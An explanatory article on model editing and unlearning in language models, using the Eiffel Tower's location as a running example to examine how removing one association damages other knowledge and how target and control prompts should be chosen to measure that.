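# Collateral damage in targeted model editing: testing whether other knowledge survives when one association is removed

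## What does it mean to remove one association, and what is collateral damage?

Model editing means changing a trained language model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or internal activations (the numbers it computes for each text) to alter one chosen piece of its behaviour without retraining it. One common target is an association, a link the model makes between a subject and an object through a relation. Researchers write an association as a triple, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Before any edit, the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris", and after a successful removal it no longer does. Collateral damage is any unintended change outside that target. For example, the model may give the wrong location for the Louvre, fail to recall the tower's height, or stop producing readable sentences.

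People want to remove personal data, dangerous knowledge and factual errors from models. No one needs a model to forget where the Eiffel Tower stands, but it is a harmless test case with results anyone can check. European and Californian privacy laws let people ask for the deletion of their personal data, and *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives these laws as a main reason for removing single items from models. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2021 the chatbot Iruda had revealed real people's home addresses and bank account numbers, which led to a lawsuit. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) aimed to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons. Collateral damage can defeat the purpose in all of these cases. For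 example, if correcting one error spoils five neighbouring facts, the model ends up less accurate than it was.

### How a model completes a factual prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A factual prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the association shows up as a high probability for the object.

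Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, define a knowledge association as the model's whole probability distribution over next tokens at the first position where the content of the answer appears. Their example is a question about Stephen King's first published novel. In the reply "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the title answers the question. The other words are ordinary English, and the edited model should still be able to write them.

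The model turns a prompt into probabilities by passing it through a stack of layers. It holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer adds to these vectors. Attention modules carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the vector at a single position. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated which of these computations matter for a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they reset individual internal states to their original values to see which ones restored "Seattle". Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state,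 at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

The MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that position. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve a subject's properties once its name is complete, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt. They could test this idea by editing the model. If an MLP matrix stores the tower's location, changing that matrix in the right way should change the location the model gives for the tower and leave other facts alone. In this kind of research, collateral damage is evidence as well as a nuisance, because an edit that also changes the location the model gives for the Louvre provides little evidence about where the model stores the tower's location in particular.

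### Removal is harder to define than replacement

In the best-known edit involving the Eiffel Tower, Meng and colleagues replaced the tower's location. They changed a small set of weights in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, so that it put the tower in Rome. The change carried over to other contexts, and the edited model suggested places in Rome when asked about nearby sites.

In the notation of Li and colleagues, *f*₀ is the original model and *f* is the edited one. Replacing an association requires *f*(*x*) = *y*\* for prompts *x* about the target, where *y*\* is the new answer, so there is a right answer to check against. Removing it requires only *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*, where *y* is the old answer, so "Rome", "Lyon", "I don't know" and a row of commas would all qualify. Both require *f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) for all other prompts.

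Researchers have defined what should remain after removal in different ways. Li and colleagues use a refusal as the "empty" answer, so removal becomes a replacement whose new object is "I don't know". *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) likewise aims at uncertain or null responses. Xu and colleagues asked models about invented facts and found that their predictions were much more spread out than for memorised ones. They then built a training term that pushes predictions for the forgotten answer towards the same spread. Jang and colleagues count a passage as forgotten once the model reproduces no more of it than it does, on average, of text it was not trained on.

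Most of these are based on one ideal, a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Such a model is usually too expensive to build, and it is also an awkward standard for the Eiffel Tower example. A model that had never read where the tower stands might still guess Paris from the French name and the French engineer. Driving the probability of "Paris" to zero would therefore go further than making the model ignorant of the tower's location.

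Removing an association can unintentionally replace it with another. When Farrell and colleagues suppressed a single internal feature in a Gemma model of about 2 billion parameters, its answer to one multiple-choice question went from near-certainty on the correct option to near-certainty on a particular wrong one. They leave open whether that is better or worse than random guessing. It might be acceptable for a deletion request, but for a medical fact, giving a confident new falsehood is plainly worse than giving no answer.

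People disagree about which baseline to use when checking that everything else has stayed the same. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) counts a loss as collateral only where a retrained model would have kept the prediction. *PreUnlearn* (2026) sorts losses by distance into intended damage, damage in the same domain and damage in irrelevant domains. In the running example, these could be losing the tower's location, the location of the Louvre and the boiling point of ethanol. The retraining baseline is more principled, but in practice the unedited model is nearly always the only one available for comparison.

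### Four ways of removing it

One way to remove an association is to make a small change to one weight matrix. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), developed by Meng and colleagues, treats an MLP matrix as a store that maps a key representing a subject to a value representing what the model has stored about it. ROME changes the matrix so that the key for "Eiffel Tower" returns a different value, while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. It was designed to replace associations, but it can also remove one if the new object is a refusal. The same is true of its descendants AlphaEdit and MEMIT, the latter of which makes many edits at once.

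Ordinary training lowers a loss, −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₍<ₜ₎), which is small when the model gives each token of a text a high probability after the tokens before it. Gradient ascent raises that loss instead, and Jang and colleagues applied it to the text to be forgotten, called the forget set. Since the loss has no upper limit, many later methods add a retain set, texts on which training aims to preserve the model's behaviour. RMU, a widely used related method, pushes the model's internal representations of the forget set towards random vectors and preserves those of the retain set.

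A third approach subtracts a change in weights. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a copy of a model on a task, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. To remove the Eiffel Tower's association with Paris, one would fine-tune on sentences that place it there and subtract that change. Their experiments removed whole skills and toxic language, so applying the method to a single fact is an extrapolation.

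The last approach leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model runs. Farrell and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many features, of which only a few are active at a time and some are easy to interpret. Whenever a chosen feature became active, they set it to a fixed negative value. The knowledge stays in the weights, so this protects a model only if outsiders cannot download it. Two later methods edit the weights instead. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) presents PISCES, which edits MLP weights. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) presents EMBER, which edits the vectors the model first uses to represent each token.

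Nearly all of these methods have an adjustable edit strength, written α, that scales the edit, and α = 0 means no edit. The clearest example is EMBER, which finds the part of a token's vector that belongs to the unwanted concept and subtracts α times that part, so α = 1 removes exactly that part and anything above 1 subtracts more than was there. A negative edit subtracts a direction, or drives a feature below zero, to suppress what it represents. Setting a feature to exactly zero is milder, and Farrell and colleagues found it ineffective.

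Edit strengths from different papers are not on the same scale, and a strength of zero does not always mean no edit. In PISCES, the strength parameter sets how far below zero the unwanted features are pushed, so a strength of zero still switches them off. Gradient ascent has no single strength parameter; the learning rate and the number of training steps determine the strength instead.

### Three questions for the edited model

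Is the target gone? Do the controls survive? Does the model still write sensibly? Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these efficacy, specificity and coherence, and score each one separately. (They also retrain the edited model briefly on related text to see whether the knowledge comes back, which is a tougher version of the first question.)

Answering the first question requires target prompts, whose answers depend on the association to be removed, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The second requires control prompts, whose answers should stay the same after the edit, such as "The Louvre is located in the city of" or "The Eiffel Tower is made of". Specificity, which some papers call locality, is the degree to which the edit leaves such non-target behaviour unchanged. To answer the third question, a person or another model has to read longer passages of the edited model's text.

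A single score can be badly wrong, and gradient ascent is the standard warning. Li and colleagues used it to remove 40 real-world facts from two models of about 7 billion parameters. Measured by word overlap with the correct answers, both models scored zero on the forgotten facts, a perfect result, and also zero on the facts they were supposed to keep. Ilharco and colleagues saw the same thing in GPT-2 Large when they tried to remove toxic language:

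| Edit to GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Subtracted weight difference | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so the model in the last row produces no toxic sentences because it can no longer produce sentences at all. Gradient ascent does not always have this result. Jang and colleagues report that it caused little or no loss of general ability in their larger models (up to 2.7 billion parameters), though making a model forget many passages at once did substantial harm.

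Total collapse is at least easy to notice. The more awkward edits pass two of the tests and fail the third.

An edit that is too weak may leave other knowledge intact but fail to remove its target. For example, a model edited to forget where the Eiffel Tower is might still write fluently and place the Louvre in Paris, but also still give the Eiffel Tower's location. Li and colleagues got this kind of result when they used GRACE, an editor that keeps its corrections in a separate lookup table, to remove invented contract details. Both models perfectly answered the questions about what they were meant to retain and about what they were meant to forget.

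Or suppose the model has lost the tower's location and still writes fluently, but can no longer place the Louvre or Notre-Dame either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured a similar case using ELM, a fine-tuning method, on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They were removing whole concepts such as Harry Potter, a larger edit than removing one triple. Accuracy on the target fell to 15% of the unedited model's score, while coherence stayed at 99.3%. Accuracy on similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings*, dropped to 53.9%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only to 89.3%, so an evaluator who used only that exam as a control would have missed most of the damage.

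The choice of controls also matters for image-recognition models. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), subtracting a weight difference from such models cut accuracy on the removed task from 58% to 28%. Accuracy on two general image tests also fell, by less than two points on ImageNet but by more than thirteen on CIFAR-100.

In the remaining case, the edited model gives no city for the Eiffel Tower and answers "Paris" for the Louvre, but then keeps repeating "Paris". This edit passes if the evaluator scores only the first word after each prompt. Meng and colleagues found a similar failure when they used an older editor, KE, to make GPT-2 XL say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. When the edited model described his career, it ended up repeating the word "medicine". They saw the repetition only because they let the model write past the first word. This is not a pure example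 of repetition, because KE also changed the profession of an unrelated physicist, Robert Millikan.

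## Which target prompts show that the association is gone?

After an edit, the model may stop completing "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris". That shows a change in its response to one string of words. People can ask for the same fact in many other ways, and edits often leave some of them working, so a tester needs several target prompts. For the running example, these six cover the main failures that researchers have found:

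| Kind of prompt | Example | What it means if the association is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of | The edit did not work |
| Paraphrase | Where should I travel to see the Eiffel Tower? | The edit depends on the original wording |
| Reverse question | Which tower stands in Paris? | The edit changed only one direction of the link |
| Multiple choice | The Eiffel Tower is in: A. Lyon, B. Paris, C. Rome, D. Madrid | The model can still recognise the answer, even if it no longer produces it |
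| Free generation | Write a short guide to a day at the Eiffel Tower | The first words of the reply changed, but the fact comes out later |
| Another language | Dans quelle ville se trouve la tour Eiffel ? | The edit depends on English |

The tester should run every prompt on the unedited model first, because a question that model can't answer can't show whether the edit worked. For the reverse question, the tester should look specifically for "Eiffel Tower", because "The Montparnasse Tower" is also a correct answer and doesn't show that the edit failed.

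### How the form of the question changes the result

Even paraphrases, the mildest variation, weaken most edits. Li and colleagues removed 40 real-world facts from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and had GPT-4 reword the questions about them. They scored each reply by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. For WISE, an editor that stores its changes in a side memory of extra weights, the score rose from 0.28 on the original questions to 0.46 on the reworded ones. For AlphaEdit, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.14. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for scientific claims. Models made many errors on the questions used during unlearning but far fewer on reworded versions.

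The measured effect of unlearning depends on the prompt's format. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tried to remove knowledge about 200 famous people and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Training the model to refuse direct questions cut that probability by 58.12% on direct questions, 34.03% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 5% on multiple choice. Gradient ascent on ordinary text about these people cut it by 48.95% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20.03% on multiple choice.

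The two methods seem to fail for different reasons. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse a particular kind of question, so the model refuses less often as questions look less like the training examples. Gradient ascent makes particular tokens less likely. If training has suppressed "1947" as Stephen King's year of birth, the model can still pick the letter A when 1947 is option A, because training did not suppress the letter. In the Eiffel Tower example, an edit could make "Paris" less likely without affecting the option letter "B".

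Suslik and colleagues asked the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form, covering 18 whole concepts such as Harry Potter and World War II. After RMU removed a concept from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the model answered 7.3% of open-ended questions correctly, down from 52.3%, and 43.4% of multiple-choice questions, down from 73.3%. Guessing gives 25% on multiple choice, so the model could still recognise a good deal of the knowledge. But on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RMU reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 22.8%, slightly below chance.

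The question format can affect which method looks better. With CRISP, a method that fine-tunes a model to suppress features related to a concept, the Gemma model scored 32.9% on multiple-choice questions and 2.1% on open-ended ones (lower is better). Adding EMBER improved the multiple-choice score to 29.2% but worsened the open-ended score to 10.1%.

A single multiple-choice question about an association shows almost nothing, since a model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. Shuffling the options over many runs, or recording probabilities, makes the question more informative. The conclusion can also depend on whether the tester scores the letter the model gives the highest probability or the full text of the answer. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), further training appeared to restore the original model's accuracy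 under letter scoring but not under text scoring.

### Reverse questions and other languages

Models that learn "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B, a failure called the reversal curse. Edits have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) tested an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model with reverse questions after edits that replaced one fact with another. For most methods, the original answer stayed much more probable than the new one, and the margin was about the same as before the edit or larger. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the point that an editing method can change the forward association without changing reverse retrieval.

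*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) states that all editing algorithms have this problem. That is slightly too strong, because in the LLaMA-3 tests IKE, which supplies the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights alone, did make the new answer more probable. But IKE can't remove a fact from the model itself. All of these edits replaced one fact with another. Removal only requires the old answer to disappear, but most of the edits failed at that too. For personal data, the reverse question could matter more than the forward one, because a model that no longer gives a person's address might still name the person when someone asks who lives there.

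Forgetting also carries over poorly between languages. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) covers 174 languages and scripts. After unlearning in one of them, fewer than 20% of the alternative routes to the knowledge were blocked as fully as the one through the language used for unlearning. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) similarly reports that forgetting in earlier studies was often incomplete and uneven. A likely reason, given in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), is that a model's representations of a fact in different languages only partly overlap, so an edit aimed at one leaves traces in the others.

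French, the obvious second language for prompts about the Eiffel Tower, is an easy test. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that forgetting was mostly language-specific, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. "Paris" is also spelled the same in both, so an edit that suppresses the word in English could suppress it in French without changing the underlying fact. A language with another script, such as Russian or Japanese, is a harder test.

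### What should the model say instead?

If none of the six prompts brings back the association, the model might instead output a refusal ("I can't help with that"), a statement of ignorance ("I don't know where it is"), a different city each time, or a confident claim that the tower is in Rome.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, argue that a model should admit ignorance of what it has unlearned. They call a model dishonest about forgotten knowledge if it confidently reconstructs that knowledge, invents a substitute, or claims ignorance but drops the claim when asked again. By this standard, random guesses fail, and a plausible falsehood is worse because it misleads the user more than admitting uncertainty would. In their example, a model made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks, after unlearning with RMU.

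A spread of guesses may be closer than "I don't know" to how a model that never learned the fact would behave. Requiring "I don't know" tests whether the model acknowledges that it lacks the fact, as well as whether it lacks it. This is probably the better requirement for most practical purposes, but a model can also meet it more easily while still retaining the fact.

Ye and colleagues' method instead redirects the model's internal representation of one subject to another. In their example, they map Stephen King to Donald Trump, so that questions about King draw on what the model has stored about Trump. They report that this works across question formats and produces natural replies. But those replies are confident wrong answers, which Gu and colleagues would count as dishonest. The method is also much too broad for removing one association. Redirecting the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum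 would change the model's answers about its height, material and designer as well as its location.

Refusals should also be tested with a follow-up question. Gu and colleagues tested two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about hazardous biology. A model treated with RMU replied that it didn't know on only 1.36% of the questions. Further training on "I don't know" replies raised this to 63.41%, but the model refused both the first question and a simple follow-up in only 26.17% of all cases. Their own method, which steers the model's internal state towards the one it has when refusing, reached 60.86% on the first question and 45.42% on both.

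A model can also answer "I don't know" while still having the knowledge. One method that trained only on refusals produced many of them, yet the model kept a high score on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option is also an unreliable test. Models treated with variants of gradient ascent chose that option very often, but they also chose it when Gu and colleagues replaced its text with "I like the weather in California". One such model had been avoiding the first four positions. When the researchers shuffled the options, it picked "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

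### Refusals from editing methods

Li and colleagues gave editors a refusal as the new answer and compared them with standard unlearning methods. These are their scores for Llama 2 on the 40 real-world facts, where the unedited model scored 0.82 on the full set of facts:

| Editor | Forgotten facts (lower is better) | Same facts, reworded (lower is better) | Retained facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
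| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

WISE and AlphaEdit perform best, but Li and colleagues' results for Mistral, another model of about 7 billion parameters, do not support their description of both methods as consistently good. On Mistral, WISE scored 0.05 on the forgotten facts but only 0.13 on the retained ones. AlphaEdit did better, scoring 0.26 and 0.66 respectively.

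ROME and MEMIT wrecked the model because 40 separate edits moved its weights too far. This result is weak evidence about the effect of a single edit. Li and colleagues found a partial remedy that works only for removal. Many questions can share the answer "I don't know", so they combined every five questions into one edit, which reduced 80 edits to 16. They rated the result by adding the retained-facts score to 1 minus the forgotten-facts score, so a perfect rating is 2. ROME then reached 1.622 and MEMIT 1.632, close to AlphaEdit's 1.636.

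A model can score low on the forgotten facts and still give nonsensical replies. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the model edited with AlphaEdit answered "204 years ago." The model edited with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, gave an off-topic reply about where Jane Austen was born. That reply still named her, which a scorer who looked only at the first word would have missed. Twenty people rated the trustworthiness of such replies from 1 to 5. WISE got about 3 and AlphaEdit about 2, although the AlphaEdit model had forgotten more. When the model wrote a refusal suited to each question before the edit, AlphaEdit's rating rose slightly and WISE's fell slightly.

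### Has the edit erased the fact or suppressed it?

A model that passes every target prompt may still contain the association. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this for ROME and MEMIT in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, using three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They made thousands of edits that each replaced a fact, such as changing what Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. They then trained a single mask, which sets some of the weights in an edited layer to zero, to restore the original answers across 3,000 edits, and applied it to 1,700 edits not used in its training.

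The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the layer. It made the original answer more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of the unseen edits, depending on the method and model, compared with 0% to 7.2% before masking. Deleting part of an edited layer should weaken the edit, but the return of the old answer suggests that it was still in the model, because a mask trained on other facts could hardly have supplied it. The unseen facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask might work less well on other relations.

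Holmov and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in the two smaller models. They found that an edit writes an unusually strong signal at the edited layer, and attention in later layers picks up that signal rather than the original fact. The MLPs beyond the edited layer behave much as before. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that the edits depend on this mechanism. The result probably carries over to edits that replace a fact with a refusal, since ROME would make them in the same way, but this has not been tested.

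Suslik and colleagues found that methods designed to remove knowledge can suppress it instead. The Llama model that scored below chance on multiple choice after RMU also answered only 4.2% of open-ended questions correctly, so the knowledge looked gone in both formats. After brief further training on related text that left out the answers, its multiple-choice score rose to 70%, compared with 84.4% before any edit. Their most durable combination, which edits both the embeddings and the MLP weights, limited the score after retraining to 35%. These edits targeted whole concepts, and a single association might behave differently.

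Target prompts can show that an association has survived, but they cannot prove its erasure. Suppressing the association across all six kinds of prompt may still be enough for a company that does not release the model's weights.

### Why a control score needs a target score beside it

GRACE removed none of the invented contract details and did little to the real-world facts either. Its score of 0.82 on retained facts is the best in the table above and matches the unedited model, but its 0.80 on the reworded questions is almost what one would expect with no edit. An evaluator who looked only at control prompts would rank GRACE first, tied with leaving the model unedited.

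The target and retained-knowledge scores need to be reported separately, because a combined score can be nearly the same for an unedited model and a badly damaged one. On the combined scale from Li and colleagues, an unedited model scores about 1 because it retains everything, while ROME's 40 separate edits scored 1.03 because the model could answer almost nothing. Both scores should also come from the same question format. In the study of scientific claims, retained knowledge dropped most on fill-in-the-blank questions, so pairing a fill-in-the-blank target with multiple-choice controls could make an edit look more precise than it was.

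## Which facts should survive, and which control prompts test them?

When the target is the Eiffel Tower's location, the boiling point of ethanol and the location of the Louvre are obvious controls. Facts closer to the target are harder to classify, such as that the tower is in France's capital or that it stands on the Champ de Mars, a park in Paris. Before running the prompts, the tester has to decide whether each of these facts should survive, because otherwise a changed answer could count as either success or damage.

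### Facts that give the target away

"The Eiffel Tower is in France's capital" restates the target fact, with a description in place of "Paris". *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) warns that knowledge can survive removal in this way, through aliases and equivalent descriptions. If the tester used the sentence as a control, an edit that failed to remove the target fact would get credit for preserving other knowledge.

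The Champ de Mars is a less direct case. A model could stop giving the tower's city but keep two other facts, that the tower stands on the Champ de Mars and that the Champ de Mars is in Paris. Anyone who asks for both can deduce the city. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this superficial unlearning. It proposes a stricter standard, deep unlearning, which requires that the target can't be deduced from the remaining facts using a given set of inference rules. Deleting everything would meet this standard, so the paper also defines a minimal version, which keeps as many other facts as possible.

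Even the minimal version doesn't determine which fact to remove. Removing either the tower's link to the park or the park's link to Paris breaks the chain, but the second option also removes the location of a large Parisian park. Many other chains could also reveal the city, because the tower stands beside the Seine, in the seventh arrondissement and across the river from the Trocadéro. An edit that broke them all would do a lot of damage to the model's knowledge of Paris just to remove one fact about a tower. To remove someone's home address, however, it might be worth losing a few facts about the street.

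### Should the consequences of an edit change too?

On one view, some related facts should change when a fact is edited, so an unchanged answer can be a mistake. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) argues that editing a fact implies further updates to related facts. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also say that the tower is in Italy. The paper tested prominent editing methods and found that they often failed to make such updates consistently. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *KnowledgeSmith*. If an edit makes Lyon the capital of France, a coherent model should no longer say that the Eiffel Tower is in France's capital.

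The other answer is that only the named association should change. This rule is simpler because a tester can apply it without working out what else the edit implies. It also suits narrow requests and experiments on where a model stores a particular association. But it allows an edited model to give contradictory answers, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and that it is in France.

The term "ripple effects" is confusing because *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses it mainly for unwanted side effects, while another paper uses it for desirable effects.

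For each edit, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, list facts that should change with it and facts that should stay the same. If an athlete changes teams, for example, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality shouldn't. On the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the five editing methods they tested correctly updated an average of 62.53% of the facts that should have changed, and wrongly changed 64.74% of those that should have stayed the same. Methods that made more of the wanted changes didn't always do more damage. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to update related facts, made the most wanted changes (68.23%) and the fewest unwanted ones (54.46%). AlphaEdit made almost as many wanted changes (66.83%) but the most unwanted ones (71.19%).

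When an edit replaces a fact, there is a strong case for updating its consequences too, because the new answer determines what they should be. If the Eiffel Tower is now in Rome, its country has to be Italy, and the tester can check for that. Removal is harder because there is no new answer to work from. If the model only loses the tower's city, nothing follows about the country. Plenty of people know that the tower is in France but would have to guess the city. So "France" could reasonably survive, even though the model may have learned it from the same sentences as "Paris" and it makes Paris the obvious guess.

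*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes replacing a fact as working forward from the changed premise to its consequences, and removing one thoroughly as working backward to the premises that could rebuild it. Luo and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of probabilities, with an edit pushing the model towards a chosen answer and unlearning pushing it towards a neutral distribution that favours none. They compared AlphaEdit with an unlearning method, ReLearn, on 13 models of 1 to 123 billion parameters. AlphaEdit could alter related facts unintentionally, while unlearning mostly failed to spread beyond its target. However, their unlearning runs redirected the models to a rewritten fact instead of leaving them without one, so the comparison may not apply to true removal.

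The report should treat these disputed facts as a separate class from the target prompts and the controls. For the running example, this class would include restatements (the tower is in France's capital), premises (the tower is on the Champ de Mars, the Champ de Mars is in Paris) and broader facts such as the tower's country. The report should give the number of each that survived, so that readers can interpret the results according to their purpose. Someone handling a deletion request would see a surviving premise as a leak, while someone studying how models store facts would see a lost premise as damage. The tester should choose these facts before the edit, because afterwards it is tempting to reclassify any control that the edit broke as a disputed fact.

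### Six tiers of controls

With the disputed facts set aside, the remaining controls fall into tiers according to what they share with the target:

| Tier | Example prompt | Answer that should survive | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, other relation | The Eiffel Tower is made of | iron | The edit damaged the model's knowledge of the tower in general |
| Same relation and object, other subject | The Louvre is located in the city of | Paris | The edit suppressed "Paris" as an answer, or spread to similar subjects |
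| Same relation, other object | The Colosseum is located in the city of | Rome | The edit damaged questions about location in general |
| Same topic | The Arc de Triomphe was commissioned by | Napoleon | The edit damaged knowledge of French landmarks |
| Unrelated facts | The chemical symbol for gold is | Au | The edit damaged factual recall broadly |
| Ordinary text | A page from a news story or novel | The text's own next words | The edit damaged the model's use of language |

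Comparing results across tiers is more informative than looking at any single tier. Suppose the edited model fails on the Louvre but gets the Colosseum right. The edit may have made the model less likely to answer "Paris" to any prompt, or it may have affected only subjects that resemble the Eiffel Tower. A prompt that uses a different relation but has the same answer, such as "The 1900 Summer Olympics took place in the city of", helps separate these explanations. If the model fails on that too, the edit has probably made it less likely to answer "Paris" in general.

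The best controls have one short, undisputed answer. "The Eiffel Tower is named after" is too easy, because the answer is in the prompt. The Paris Opera is a poor neighbouring subject because its name also gives away the answer, the city. The tower's height is awkward too, since sources give different figures depending on whether they include the antennas, and a model can state it in feet or metres.

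Each tier needs many prompts, because with only ten, one chance result moves the score by ten percentage points. The prompts also need to cover many subjects, since ten wordings of the Louvre question mostly test the same fact.

Unrelated facts are the easiest controls to collect, but they can be very insensitive to damage. Meng and colleagues used zsRE, an older question set that tests each edit with one unrelated fact. None of the editors they ran on GPT-2 XL reduced accuracy on those facts by more than about one percentage point. Questions about neighbouring subjects revealed much more damage. When they edited GPT-J by ordinary fine-tuning, it learned every new fact but got nearly 90% of these questions wrong. Unrelated facts are still worth including because some methods damage distant knowledge. In *RippleBench* (2025), all eight unlearning methods caused some loss of accuracy on topics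 far from the target.

### Neighbourhood prompts in CounterFact

The most widely used controls come from CounterFact, the benchmark Meng and colleagues built to replace such weak tests. Each of its 21,919 records has a false fact to insert into a model and prompts for checking the result. To find controls for an edit, they collected other subjects that share the same relation and original object. For example, one record changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Montesquieu was also a native French speaker, so "The native language of Montesquieu is" becomes a neighbourhood prompt. For the Eiffel Tower, the same method would give the Louvre and Notre-Dame, which form the second tier in the table.

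Meng and colleagues chose these neighbours to detect edits that change more than the target fact. An editing method can make a model give English as Darrieux's language by making it give English as everyone's. That edit would fail the neighbourhood prompts, which a model passes only if it gives the original answer a higher probability than the new one.

Control prompts with the same object as the targeted fact may matter even more for removals than for edits that substitute a new answer. The easiest way to stop a model from saying "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" is to make "Paris" unlikely everywhere, and a prompt about the Louvre's location would reveal this. But in a removal there is no new answer to compare with "Paris", so the tester needs another rule for deciding whether the model has passed.

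CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts don't mention the edited subject, so they can't show whether changing the Eiffel Tower's location also changes the model's answer about what it is made of. They also don't test the same relation with other objects, so they would miss an edit that damaged only the model's answer about where the Colosseum is. The next two groups of experiments found large side effects using prompts that mention the edited subject.

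### Putting the edited statement before the control

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues noticed in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) that an edit could affect unrelated prompts if the text had just mentioned the edited subject. They used the editing method ROME to make a small version of GPT-2 place the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" and gave higher scores to related words such as "Vatican". They call this effect "loud facts".

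To measure the problem, they built CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. The Montesquieu control becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still French. These are the results for GPT-J, given as the share of controls on which the model preferred the right answer to the edit's new one:

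| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The top row shows that the extra sentence lowers the unedited model's score too. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that this may be recency bias, a tendency to repeat whatever appeared most recently in the text. The drop from 0.79 to 0.33 therefore overstates ROME's effect. A fairer measure is the gap between each editor and the unedited model on the same prompts. For ROME, the gap grows from 4 points on CounterFact to 30 on CounterFact+, and for MEMIT from 1 to 23. For constrained fine-tuning, which limits how much any weight can change, it grows only from 4 to 9.

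The ranking therefore reverses, with MEMIT doing the least damage on the original controls and constrained fine-tuning doing the least on the new ones. It also reverses on two smaller GPT-2 models. On the larger of these, ROME scored 0.76 on CounterFact but only 0.14 on CounterFact+, where the unedited model scored 0.52. Constrained fine-tuning's edits carry over much less well to paraphrases of the target, however, so doing less damage on the new controls doesn't make it the better editor.

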